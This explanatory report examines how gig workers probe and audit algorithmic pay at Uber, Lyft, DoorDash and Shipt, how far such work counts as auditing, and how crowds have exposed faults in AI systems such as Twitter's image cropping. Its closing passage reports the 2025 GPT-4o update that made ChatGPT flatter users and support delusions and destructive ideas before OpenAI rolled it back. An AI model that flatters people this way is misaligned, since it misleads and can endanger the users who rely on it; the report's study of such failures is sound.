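If Uber offers $11 first, drivers who want at least $14 refuse. On the next trip, Uber offers $8 to everyone who accepted and $14 to everyone who refused. A driver willing to work for $8 can therefore accept the first offer and gain $3 now, or refuse it and gain $6 on the next trip. If these drivers value money from the next trip half as much as money now, the two options are equally good, and Kala assumes that they accept. In this example, the strategy pays off for Uber if more than half of the drivers are willing to work for $8.

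Drivers who ignore the future do worse because they would accept $8 in the first round, so Uber wouldn't need to offer them $11. Kala concludes that drivers can raise their pay by refusing some good early offers, much as some forum members advise.

The game shows that the theory makes economic sense, but not that Uber acts on it. It also leaves out competition. A driver offered $8 by Uber may have an $11 offer from Lyft on the same phone, and the passenger may cancel while Uber waits to see which drivers refuse.

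### Three drivers in Florida and Texas

*Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026), published in July in a trade magazine for personnel managers, said two research teams had shown how algorithmic pay finds the minimum a worker will accept. It was referring to Sherman's work and the UK study by Binns and colleagues, not to Kala's work.

Sherman analysed 50,000 rides by three experienced drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. Their share fell to about 60 cents around 2019, and Sellers reports that Uber's average take rate has now passed 50 percent in many US cities. Uber has called Sherman's earlier take-rate figures "wildly and historically misleading", and it subtracts insurance and payments to third parties before calculating its own. In Kala's larger sample, drivers received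 64 percent and Uber kept 23, so the take rate would be 36 percent if it counted everything drivers did not receive, but 23 percent if it counted only what Uber kept.

Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips that one driver made along the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating costs Uber reported for them ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, the hour and the type of service didn't explain the variation, but the passenger's price and the driver's pay did. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is "pricing workers".

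The trips give good reason to doubt that the reported costs reflect the risk of each journey. If Uber calculates these costs from what is left after paying the driver and taking its fee, they would be higher when the passenger pays more or the driver gets less, regardless of the risk. But all 100 trips had the same driver, so they can't show whether Uber would have paid another driver a different amount.

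### The claim in Amsterdam

On 2 September 2026, WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. It had sent Uber a formal warning in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's notice *Invitation* (2025). The case covers any driver who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. That is about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner.

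WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the summons, gives three legal grounds, all under the GDPR:

- Uber sets pay and assigns trips by fully automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, which Article 22 generally forbids.
- Uber trained its software on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and without telling them enough about it.
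- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States from August 2021 to November 2023 without the required safeguards.

The foundation wants the court to stop the first two practices, make Uber destroy the data it used for them, and award compensation. It asks for lost income, damages for surveillance and uncertainty, and the money Uber gained from using the data.

The summary doesn't allege that Uber offers each driver the lowest pay that driver will accept, so WIE International could win without proving it. A pay formula that treated every driver alike could still be an unlawful automated decision. Even if Uber does set pay this way, WIE International could lose, for example if the court found that Uber's decisions fell under an exception to Article 22.

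The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate of the lost income from Oxera, an economics consultancy, based on records from drivers' access requests. Oxera found that 48 percent of the Dutch drivers in the data had lost hourly pay and were worse off by an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK, 66.7 percent had lost pay and were worse off by an average of £5,337 a year. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* gives the hourly losses after inflation as €7.15 for the Dutch drivers and £3.44 for the UK drivers.

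Those averages cover only drivers whose pay fell. If pay had risen for some drivers and fallen for others at random, about half would have lost pay, and their average loss could still be large. The Dutch figure of 48 percent is close to half, so it is weak evidence of whether dynamic pay lowered Dutch drivers' pay overall. Chance is a less likely explanation for the UK figure, though drivers who request their records may have had more trouble than most.

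Uber said it had not yet seen the claim but "categorically" rejected the allegations. It said that it calculates fares from real-time information about the trip, that drivers see their earnings and the destination before accepting, and that the percentage it keeps has stayed relatively flat.

Drivers pay nothing to take part in the case. According to Worker Info Exchange (WIE) International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Innsworth Capital is funding it and would receive up to 25 percent of any compensation, or 22.5 percent from union members. WIE International says it will try to make Uber pay this fee instead.

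The latest public step is the claim's entry in the Dutch courts' register of collective actions. The court must decide whether WIE International may bring the case before it considers Uber's pay system. According to *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA*, a summary by the law firm Wijn & Stael, the Dutch Supreme Court has held that such an organisation needs the support of a large enough share of the people it represents.

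## How do platforms respond, and when does probing become gaming?

In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, worked out how to trigger surge pricing. WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes 120 to 150 drivers waiting in a parking lot for the evening rush. Several times a night, they all turned off their apps for a minute or two, so the software found no drivers nearby and raised the price. One driver said they did this five minutes before a plane landed, and that the surge was $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

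The trick made money because the surge did not vanish as soon as 150 cars reappeared on the map, so drivers who came back online could lock in the higher fare. A researcher could have published the same discovery as a flaw in surge pricing, but the drivers used it to charge passengers more. They said Uber was underpaying them and keeping 35 to 40 percent of fares.

Lyft told Gizmodo that fraudulent behaviour breaks its rules and that drivers can lose their accounts for it. Uber said it may log out drivers who consistently decline trips, though they don't permanently lose their accounts for declining. Either company could also have changed its software to ignore brief mass log-offs.

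### Tools that show drivers more

Platforms have also acted against tools that mostly give workers information. DoorDash couriers used the app Para to see the full tip on an order before accepting it. Customers enter the tip when they order, but DoorDash hid some or all of it until after the delivery. Para found the amount in the data DoorDash sent to couriers' phones. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sided with the couriers, DoorDash accused Para of breaching its terms by scraping (automated copying of data), and cited privacy and security. DoorDash then stopped sending the tip information, and Para's preview stopped working.

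Privacy is a weak reason to hide a tip that the courier will see half an hour later anyway. DoorDash had a stronger commercial reason, because couriers who can see that an order pays badly will refuse it, which delays the delivery. Hidden tips can also lead couriers to accept poor offers in the hope of a large tip. An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) describes couriers disagreeing about whether to accept more orders in the hope of a rare "unicorn" or hold out for reliable middling ones.

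Uber and Lyft had earlier set similar rules for apps that let passengers compare prices. Fortune (2016) reported that the companies barred other apps, with a few exceptions, from showing their prices side by side, and that developers who did so had lost access to the companies' data.

The dispute over StopClub, a Brazilian start-up now called GigU, involves one tool that calculates how much a driver would earn from an offer and another that refuses offers automatically. Mercado&Consumo reports that Uber sued to stop some of StopClub's functions and suggested that drivers uninstall the app. StopClub complained to Cade, Brazil's competition authority, that Uber was abusing its dominant position.

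StopClub says its app only reads what the driver can already see on the screen. Uber says capturing the screen is improper sharing of information and leads drivers to break their contracts. It also gave the example of a driver in the city of Aracaju whose bot refused more than 1,100 requests in one day, potentially making over a thousand passengers wait longer. But Uber also complains that such bots refuse requests within hundredths of a second, which delays a passenger less than a driver who thinks for ten seconds and then declines. The example also isn't evidence against the calculator, which leaves the decision to the driver.

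Cade opened an inquiry in January 2025. The next month it ordered Uber to supply data on its operations, including how many drivers it had banned since 2020 and why, according to WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans Since 2020* (2025). Cade's investigators later closed the case, but in July 2026 its tribunal voted unanimously to review that decision, according to MLex's *Brazil CADE Tribunal to examine two complaints against Uber* (2026).

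In the US, drivers pay about $5 to $19 a month for similar tools such as Mystro and Maxymo. The Hustle's *The third-party apps Uber and Lyft are trying to kill* attributes their appeal to time pressure, since a driver has about 15 seconds to weigh a ride's pay, distance, duration and passenger rating. Lyft warned drivers in 2025 that they could lose their accounts for using such apps. It cited security and the sharing of login details, according to The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers. That worry is reasonable for a tool that needs the driver's password, but Lyft offered no safer way for outside tools to connect.

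### Asking the passenger

Drivers can most easily learn Uber's take rate on a trip by asking the passenger what they paid, but Uber forbids this in the UK. The ban matters more there than in places where the app shows drivers the price, because British drivers can't work out from the weekly average they get whether Uber kept 10 percent or 50 percent of a particular fare.

Uber could justify a rule against pressing passengers to discuss money by arguing that they are alone in a car with a stranger, but that doesn't explain why the app can't show the figure. Colorado requires the app to show it. Westword (2025) reports that Uber sued to stop the state's transparency laws, but a judge refused to suspend them during the case.

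### What Lyft's drivers did with more information

Lyft made a similar change voluntarily. In February 2024 it began showing drivers in its major markets what each passenger had paid and how Lyft had divided the money. It also guaranteed them at least 70 percent of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. The rest of the US followed three months later.

Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, used this delay to study the effects. They had Lyft's records of about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets. Los Angeles got the new policy first, and drivers from the neighbouring markets came under it when they first dropped off a passenger there.

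The policy raised drivers' weekly hours by an estimated 8.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the comparison. Hourly earnings rose by 18 to 75 percent in the main results, though the paper's text gives a maximum of 80.6 percent.

The larger figures are hard to believe. The 33 percent comes from comparing drivers who had joined the scheme with drivers who hadn't yet. But anyone who completed a trip in Los Angeles joined automatically, so a Los Angeles driver who still hadn't joined had stopped driving there. The comparison would show a gap in hours even if the policy had no effect. Li and colleagues also compared drivers who had all worked close to the market's boundary in the same week, which gives 19 percent. The 8.6 percent comes from comparing 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with themselves a year earlier, and is probably the safest estimate.

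The earnings figures can also mislead, because the data include every driver in every week, and weeks without any driving seem to count as $0 an hour. Suppose a driver who always makes $30 an hour goes from working two weeks in four to three. Her recorded average rises from $15 to $22.50, a gain of 50 percent, although her hourly pay hasn't changed. The hours leave out time spent waiting for a request, so the study can't show whether drivers earned more per hour in the app.

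Drivers also became somewhat more strategic. The share of their trips that began in busy areas rose by 17 percent, and the share at peak hours by 7 percent. The time between a passenger's request and the pickup rose by about 2 percent, which Li and colleagues suggest may mean that drivers had become choosier. The researchers also report that cancellations of accepted trips rose by 0.6 percent. The average cancellation rate was 3.2 percent, so this would mean about two extra cancellations in every 10,000 accepted trips, or about 60 if they meant 0.6 percentage points, as their method may imply.

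Lyft would probably welcome some of this strategy. Passengers in the busiest parts of Los Angeles got their rides about 3 percent sooner, presumably because more drivers went there. But a late cancellation leaves a passenger waiting. Platforms can cite the cancellations as evidence that transparency encourages drivers to act strategically, and drivers can reply that the effect was small and that Lyft's revenue from them also rose.

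The study can't show how much of these effects came from transparency, because the guarantee began at the same time. Drivers who had received more than 70 percent in every week before the change gained little from the guarantee, yet their hours rose by 31 percent, compared with 42 percent for the others. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that transparency mattered a good deal. But drivers may value a guarantee they haven't needed so far, and both figures come from the comparison that exaggerates the effect.

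### How a true finding expires

EntreCourier, a website for couriers, once explained how to use Para to see hidden tips, but it now says there is no way to see them. The original advice was correct until DoorDash changed its data.

A finding can also stop being true even if the platform changes nothing. Suppose a railway station produces 20 trips an hour at $15 each, or $300 an hour, and drivers elsewhere make $20 an hour. If ten drivers know about the station, they make $30 an hour each. Once fifteen know, they each make $20, no more than they would elsewhere. A driver who tries the station then may conclude that the first ten were lying, or that Uber has started penalizing drivers there.

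Drivers could sometimes tell these explanations apart. If drivers are crowding the station, earnings there should fall gradually as the tip spreads, and a similar station that nobody has written about should be unaffected. If Uber has changed the formula, earnings will probably fall suddenly at both.

A popular theory can also keep workers from collecting the evidence needed to test it. If every driver in a city believes that refusing offers leads to worse ones, nearly all of them will accept almost everything. Their pooled records will then include too few selective drivers for anyone to measure the effect of refusing.

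Workers who want to keep using a finding should therefore record its date and repeat the test regularly. An outdated finding can still support a complaint about past pay. Uber owed Samii for the miles it had left out, even if it has since changed how it measures distance.

### What a worker risks

A driver who breaks a platform's terms of service may lose their income, whereas a researcher may lose only a test account. Couriers disagreed about taking this risk when the Para app appeared. EntreCourier's *Will Para Tip Transparency Make More Money or Get You Deactivated?* describes one camp that said the app earned them much more and another that said it broke their contract with DoorDash. Uber similarly told Business Insider that drivers who use outside tools to bypass its system are breaking its rules.

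Platforms may threaten deactivation more often than they carry it out. The Rideshare Guy's *Mystro vs GigU* reported no known cases of drivers losing their accounts for using these apps after Lyft's warning. But drivers can't be sure they'll be told the real reason for a deactivation, and the threat alone can discourage people from testing anything. Drivers also complain that they can't challenge deactivations. *USA: Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app workers, sued Uber over such deactivations in April 2026.

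Breaking a website's terms is not necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers who planned to create fake accounts on job sites, against the sites' terms, would not violate the main federal anti-hacking law. Two of them, Mislove and Wilson, had audited Uber's surge prices. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't stop a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

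The safest methods are those the law explicitly protects, such as filing an access request in Europe or the UK, or writing down the prices on the screen in Colorado. The EU's Platform Work Directive also limits how platforms can close accounts, but none of these laws gives drivers a general right to experiment on the platform.

### A working test

Three things help distinguish probing from gaming: what the workers want to find out, whether they are willing to publish their method, and who loses out while it goes on. Workers who are probing have a question that could be answered either way, and they can stop once they have the answer. They may have to keep the method secret during the test, because the platform could change its behaviour if it knew, but they can publish it afterwards.

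| Practice | Purpose | Disclosure | Who bears the cost | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling pay records | To see whether pay has changed | Method and totals published | Workers, in time and privacy | Probing |
| Asking passengers what they paid | To learn the take rate | Open to the passenger | Passengers, slightly, if they mind | Probing |
| Previewing tips with Para | To choose better orders | The app was public | Customers who tip little, and DoorDash | Neither; it is informed choice |
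| Refusing offers by bot | To avoid bad trips | Often hidden from the platform | Possibly passengers and the platform | Gaming, if it harms others |
| Logging off together at the airport | To raise the fare | Hidden from passengers and platforms | Passengers | Gaming |

The cost should probably count most, because outsiders can check it but can only guess at motives. It also explains why the same act can be either probing or gaming. If the airport drivers had logged off for a few flights chosen by coin toss, recorded the prices, repaid the passengers and published the results, they would have run a decent experiment on surge pricing. Logging off several times every night taught them nothing new after the first week.

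The test doesn't show whether gaming is ever justified. The airport drivers might call their log-offs a strike over low pay, and the couriers in #DeclineNow could say the same about refusing low-paying orders together. Strikes also harm customers, but strikers normally announce what they are doing and what would make them stop.

The Uber driver who got around the limit on destination filters is harder to classify, because posting the method for anyone to check looks like probing, but using it every day looks like gaming. Other drivers may have lost trips as a result, but only Uber's records could show how many.

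## Does any of this count as auditing?

Researchers already classify some of this work as auditing. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits covering more of an AI system than its model. The 58 they kept include the Shipt pay study and Kingsley and colleagues' interviews with YouTube creators. Inclusion is limited evidence that a study counts as an audit, because Davis and colleagues deliberately avoided prescribing what an AI audit should be. They included anything that proposed, conducted, assisted with or reviewed one, and concluded that most of the collected work looked more like evaluation than formal auditing.

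People who disagree about whether drivers can audit Uber often mean different things by "audit." Accountants and safety inspectors use the word in one sense, researchers who study discrimination use it in another, and some recent writers count almost any user who notices a harm and looks into it as an auditor.

### Checking against a rule

A professional auditor compares what an organisation does with what it is supposed to do. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria, which are requirements such as a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. *Audit*, a definition page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), adds that auditors must not be responsible for whatever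 they are auditing.

An audit like this would have been easy under Shipt's old pay rule. The auditor would have drawn a sample of orders, calculated $5 plus 7.5 percent of each bill, and counted how often Shipt paid something else. Shipt's V2 and Uber's dynamic pay have no published formula to check payments against. A platform that stops publishing its rates is much harder to audit in the professional sense, even if it hands over all its records.

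Samii's check on Uber Eats distances fits this definition better than most of the larger projects do, because he had a specific figure to compare with the map.

### Probing a system

The research meaning has a separate origin in the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a later version, researchers send employers equally good résumés, choose at random whether the applicant is called Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. They argued that one person's trial and error is not enough for many problems, because software that personalises its results may treat the next user differently.

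They described five designs, and there is a rough match for each among the cases involving platforms and their workers.

| Design | What the researchers do | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the code | Outsiders reading the ranking code that Twitter published |
| Noninvasive user audit | Collect records or accounts of people's normal use | The Shipt Calculator, FairFare and the Uber records study |
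| Scraping audit | Send repeated queries to the platform | The Markup's test of blocked terms on Google Ads |
| Sock-puppet audit | Use accounts or programs that pose as ordinary users | The YouTube title test, and the 43 copies of Uber's passenger app |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit many people to run set tests | Drivers comparing offers for the same trip, if someone organised them |

Some people use "crowdsourced audit" more broadly, for any audit that pools observations from many real users. By that definition, the three pay projects in the second row would also be crowdsourced audits.

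Sandvig and colleagues had doubts about the noninvasive design and conceded that they might be "stretching a point" in calling it an audit. Nobody changes anything or assigns anything at random, so it is hard to tell what caused a result. The volunteers may also be too alike to reveal a difference between groups. The worst problem with this design is that people misremember or misreport what they did, but screenshots and trip files at least avoid that.

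Other researchers define auditing differently. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition in which the auditor repeatedly queries an algorithm and draws conclusions from its output. The YouTube testers did this, but the Shipt shoppers did not, since they were delivering groceries and only reported their pay afterwards. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) define auditing more broadly, as a systematic assessment of the harm an algorithm may do to people's rights and interests. The Shipt study easily fits this definition.

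Sandvig and colleagues also described a forum as a "proto-collaborative audit". On BiddingForTravel, people who had bid for hotel rooms on Priceline reported their bids and whether they had succeeded. Other members analysed the reports and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false. Sandvig and colleagues thought the site was too informal, but that its conclusions might be more reliable if it were slightly more systematic. Most drivers' forums are well short of this stage, though one where everyone filled in the same form after every offer would be at about the same point.

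### Noticing in the course of use

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) goes further. It defines everyday algorithm auditing as the ways ordinary users detect, understand or investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. Its best-known case is Twitter's automatic image cropping. Users noticed that it tended to keep white faces in the picture and crop out Black ones, then posted test images and argued over one another's evidence. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

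Shen and colleagues divide everyday auditing into four stages. Someone notices a problem, others become aware of it, people form and test hypotheses and, ideally, the company fixes it. Many everyday audits don't reach the last stage. They differ from crowdsourced audits in that users decide for themselves what to look at next, rather than working on tasks assigned by researchers.

The definition allows many methods, but the users have to be investigating something harmful. Drivers who share evidence that Uber is underpaying them would qualify. The driver who found a way around the limit on destination filters ran a better test than most, but his work probably wouldn't count because he wanted more trips home. The Beijing couriers who worked out that the app allows extra time in the rain probably wouldn't qualify either, because they thought the extra time was reasonable.

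The main argument for including ordinary users is that they notice things experts don't think to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. A user who attends a mosque might notice this error within a minute, whereas more testing for gender and racial bias wouldn't have found it.

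A chance observation can also lead to a formal study. The researcher Latanya Sweeney saw a Google ad that linked her name with an arrest record, and then audited how Google delivers such ads.

### Holding someone to account

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from other assessments by their purpose. It defines an audit as an independent assessment that compares a specific target with stated expectations in order to hold someone accountable. The researchers collected 341 academic studies that met this definition, leaving out papers that examined fairness or safety in the abstract. They found that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors wanted.

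*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses their work and concludes that an auditor should be able to explain why an assessment is needed, what it is meant to achieve, and how it works. Workers can usually explain the first two. For example, a shopper who thinks her pay has fallen knows why she wants it checked and what she wants to happen next.

Researchers are also trying to write fixed criteria for companies that build AI systems. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for auditing system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a user types anything. Auditors would mark each instruction as protective or problematic under eight headings, including privacy, truthfulness and manipulation. Lin and colleagues tried this on 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products. About 40 percent of the products had at least one instruction that worked against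 users, and only 24 percent had protective instructions under all eight headings.

This is still a proposal, and it covers only what developers write, so a chatbot with the instruction "NEVER lie or make things up" gets credit for it even if it makes things up. But the proposal supplies written criteria, which dynamic pay lacks. A union could draw up similar criteria for platforms, such as showing the passenger's price or giving reasons for a deactivation, and mark each company against them.

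### Six criteria and five cases

The definitions overlap enough to yield six criteria that someone could apply to a workers' project:

- **A stated question or standard.** The investigators say what they are checking, preferably before they see the results.
- **Planned sampling.** They decide in advance which cases to examine, so that they don't just collect the striking ones.
- **Independence.** They did not build or run the system and have no stake in the answer.
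- **Evidence others can check.** They publish enough for a sceptic to find their mistakes.
- **Sufficient access.** They can observe whatever the question depends on.
- **Someone obliged to answer.** The company, a regulator or a court has to respond to the findings.

None of the definitions strictly requires the last criterion, a reply from the audit's target. Birhane and colleagues ask only that an audit aim at accountability, and many academic audits would not qualify if a reply were required. This criterion is therefore better evidence of whether an audit will achieve anything than of whether the work counts as an audit.

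| Practice | Question or standard | Planned sampling | Independence | Checkable evidence | Sufficient access | Someone obliged to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum talk | Seldom | No | Partly | Seldom | No | No |
| YouTube title test | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, for titles | No |
| Shipt Calculator | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for changes in pay | No |
| FairFare | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for Uber's take rate | No |
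| Uber records study | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Forum talk is an audit only in the everyday sense. Drivers post about the trips that surprised them, nobody counts the rest, and the evidence they would need about dispatch is on Uber's servers. Their posts are still useful to auditors. Birhane and colleagues describe a first stage in which auditors work out what harm to look for, sometimes from reports by the people affected. FairFare began this way, with drivers' reports of what passengers had told them.

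The YouTube title test has the strongest case for being called an audit, although the three people who ran it had no official standing. They had a clear question, a long list of words to test and a spreadsheet that others could inspect. They audited only title words, since auditing creators' losses would have required real videos and their earnings. YouTube replied to reporters, but it didn't have to.

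The Shipt Calculator is an audit of whether pay fell for the shoppers who contributed screenshots. It used the old formula as the standard, and the screenshots showed everything needed to apply it. A strict professional might object that Shipt had no duty to keep paying the old rate, so paying less broke no requirement. ISO counts an expectation as a requirement if custom or common practice implies it, and shoppers who had worked under the same formula for years could argue that this applied to them. Shipt would presumably answer that it had announced a new formula. The study is not an audit of V2 itself, because the screenshots didn't show what V2 might depend on. Its sampling is also the weakest of the three pay projects, since shoppers chose which screenshots to send.

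FairFare's sampling was better in one respect, because drivers couldn't leave out their good trips, but the union recruited all 45 drivers. FairFare measures the take rate without comparing it with any rule. The drivers had their own idea of a fair rate, but neither Uber nor Colorado had promised them that rate. By the professional definition, FairFare is therefore a measurement, and it would become an audit if someone used it to check a guarantee such as Lyft's 70 percent. No one had to respond to its findings.

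The Uber records study is only partly an audit. Binns and colleagues audited a specific statement by comparing Uber's actual take rate with the 25 percent it claimed. They also asked whether pay had become less predictable, but they had no standard for how predictable it ought to be, so that part is better described as research. Their access was partial because Uber's files had gaps. The law requires Uber to supply those files, but not to explain what researchers find in them.

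Academic audits also have gaps. Solarova and colleagues tested TikTok against an EU law that bans advertising to minors based on profiling. They set up pairs of accounts, one posing as a minor and one as an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos in ten days. They found no sign of profiling minors in the ads covered by the law, but they did find it in other commercial videos. The study is an audit by any of the definitions, yet it relied on three pairs of accounts. Nobody should hold 258 drivers to a stricter standard on sample size, though the two samples have different weaknesses.

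### A stake in the answer

All five cases meet the definition of independence in the railway agency's note, which is only that the people examining a system did not build or run it. But nearly all of the people involved stood to gain from a particular answer, and under the previous edition of ISO's auditing guidelines, from 2018, auditors were supposed to be free from bias and conflict of interest.

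This is a serious objection. The YouTube testers included people who ran YouTube channels, and the FairFare and Uber records studies both had close ties to drivers' organisations. People in this position don't have to falsify anything to mislead themselves. Suppose a union checks 20 measures of pay, none of which has really changed, and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a drop by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a drop is

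1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

and that one is likely to end up in the press release. The FairFare organizers' search for more helpful figures carried the same risk.

However, the usual alternative is an auditor the company pays. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract with the target an internal auditor, and say that such auditors typically seek to minimise the company's liability. The company often selects them as well. Even the "independent auditors" required by the EU's Digital Services Act are internal by this definition. An auditor who hopes to be hired again can easily please the client without lying by using a small sample. If a test has only a 20 percent chance of detecting a real pay cut, the auditor will probably find no significant difference and can truthfully report that.

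Algorithm auditing currently lacks most of the safeguards that defenders of paid auditors can cite as an advantage over workers. In other fields, professional auditors may need a qualification, answer to an outside body and follow rules on how they report. A firm that certifies too many bad companies may also lose its reputation. Such safeguards would matter a good deal for algorithms, but Davis and colleagues found that fewer than 5 percent of the documents they reviewed referred to an established standard or certification, and that most of the audits had no independent outside auditor.

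The professional standard also allows for auditors who have an interest in the result. ISO distinguishes first-party audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, second-party audits, which customers and other interested parties carry out, and third-party audits, which independent bodies carry out. A supermarket's inspection of a factory that makes its ready meals is an audit even though the supermarket has a strong interest in what it finds. Its contract allows it into the factory, and if it finds rats it can buy its meals elsewhere. Drivers have just as strong an interest in what they are checking. The main difference is that they lack the supermarket's access and bargaining power, since their contracts give them no right to inspect anything and leaving may mean losing most of their income.

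Interested parties have exposed rigged software before. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American Airlines owned a reservation system, SABRE, that many travel agents used to book flights on all airlines. According to Sandvig and colleagues, agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the list was often an American one that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The rivals were far from neutral, but they were right, and American's president told Congress that favouring its own flights was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the US government required the operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how they weighted each one. No gig platform has to disclose that much to its drivers.

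Publishing the data and code can partly make up for a lack of neutrality. Binns and colleagues printed their model's scores, so a reader who trusts neither Uber nor the drivers' side can see the problem with the paper's claim about unpredictable pay. If the Shipt records were public, Shipt could drop the $55 limit, add back the excluded workers and check whether two in five still lost money.

Publication lets a critic rerun the calculation, but the critic still can't recover data from shoppers who never sent a screenshot, or analyses that a union tried and abandoned. Writing down the question and method before collecting any data would deal with the abandoned analyses. If privacy prevents investigators from publishing pay records in full, they could let a few outside researchers, ideally including one chosen by the company, work with the records under supervision.

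A study by people with a stake in the result therefore needs close checking, but it can still count as an audit. A company-funded audit with secret data, a small sample and no published method deserves less trust than the YouTube title test, even if everyone who worked on it was qualified.

### How far to stretch the word

Calling every investigation an audit is misleading, because people assume that an audit's findings have been checked. Shen and colleagues include YouTube in a list of everyday audits, where they say a group of creators found that the site's recommendation algorithm demonetised LGBTQ content, with a huge loss of advertising revenue. If this refers to the 2019 title test, it greatly overstates what the testers found. They examined monetisation, not recommendations, and their empty videos had no revenue to lose. Readers who see the finding in a list of audits may well repeat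 the overstated version.

A loose definition of auditing can also help the companies. Birhane and colleagues have warned about "audit-washing", which *Can AI be Accountable?* describes as powerful interests using audits to look accountable when they aren't. If reading complaints on a forum counts as an audit, a platform can pay someone to read its drivers' forum for a week and claim it has been audited.

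But if only professionals can audit, the people harmed have less say in what gets checked. The drivers in Colorado wanted to know about take rates, and a consultant working for Uber would probably have started with something else. Companies can also more easily dismiss what workers find, as Shipt did with the pay study. Birhane and colleagues note that outside auditors of every kind risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish.

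The professional definition has a more practical problem, because ISO's procedure assumes that the organisation cooperates. The auditor contacts the organisation, decides whether an audit is feasible and holds an opening meeting. Sandvig and colleagues expected audits of platforms to be hostile, with the guilty platforms opposing them most strongly. If an audit needs the company's agreement, a platform can prevent any audit by refusing.

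Workers should probably be able to call this auditing, as long as they say what they audited. If a union announces that it has "audited Uber", the company can reply that the union has seen the records of only 45 drivers. That reply is weaker if the union announces an audit of Uber's take rate on 76,625 rides by 45 Colorado drivers, because the union has already disclosed the number of drivers and Uber has to argue about the rides.

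## Can crowd-sourced probing evaluate AI systems from outside?

Users have found serious faults in AI systems that the companies' own tests missed. This is the main reason to think that a crowd could help with external evaluation, which is testing by people outside the organisation that built the system. In several cases the company later published its own account, which shows that users usually had the symptom right but, like drivers theorising about their pay, were much worse at guessing the cause.

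### Two faces in one picture

In September 2020, the programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall pictures on Twitter with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's automatic preview had room for only one face and showed McConnell's. It still showed McConnell's when Arcieri swapped the men's positions and tie colours.

The swaps rule out position and ties as the explanation, but photographs of two men also differ in lighting, contrast and expression. But in a larger test by the researcher Vinay Prabhu, the preview showed the Black face slightly more often, in 52 of 92 pairs, and the white face in the other 40. Software with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

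In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Twitter's own researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) joined pictures of celebrities at random and recorded which face the software chose. They found a 4 percent departure from an even split in favour of white people, with 7 percent among women and 2 percent among men. If 4 percent means that the software chose the white face in 54 of every 100 pairs, a tester would need about 1,200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. So the users were right that there was a bias, but it was much weaker than the McConnell pictures suggested, and 92 pairs were too few to detect it.

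In 2021 Twitter stopped cropping most photographs on phones, published the cropping software and offered prizes to people who could show how it caused harm. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) cites this "algorithmic bias bounty" as an example of a company involving outsiders in its audits. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces to raise the score the software gave them, and found that this tended to make them look younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that the software favored English text over Arabic. Entrants could run the software thousands of times on their own computers, whereas users testing it in 2020 had to post a picture and look at the preview.

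### ChatGPT starts to flatter

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the chatbot had become too flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognized a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

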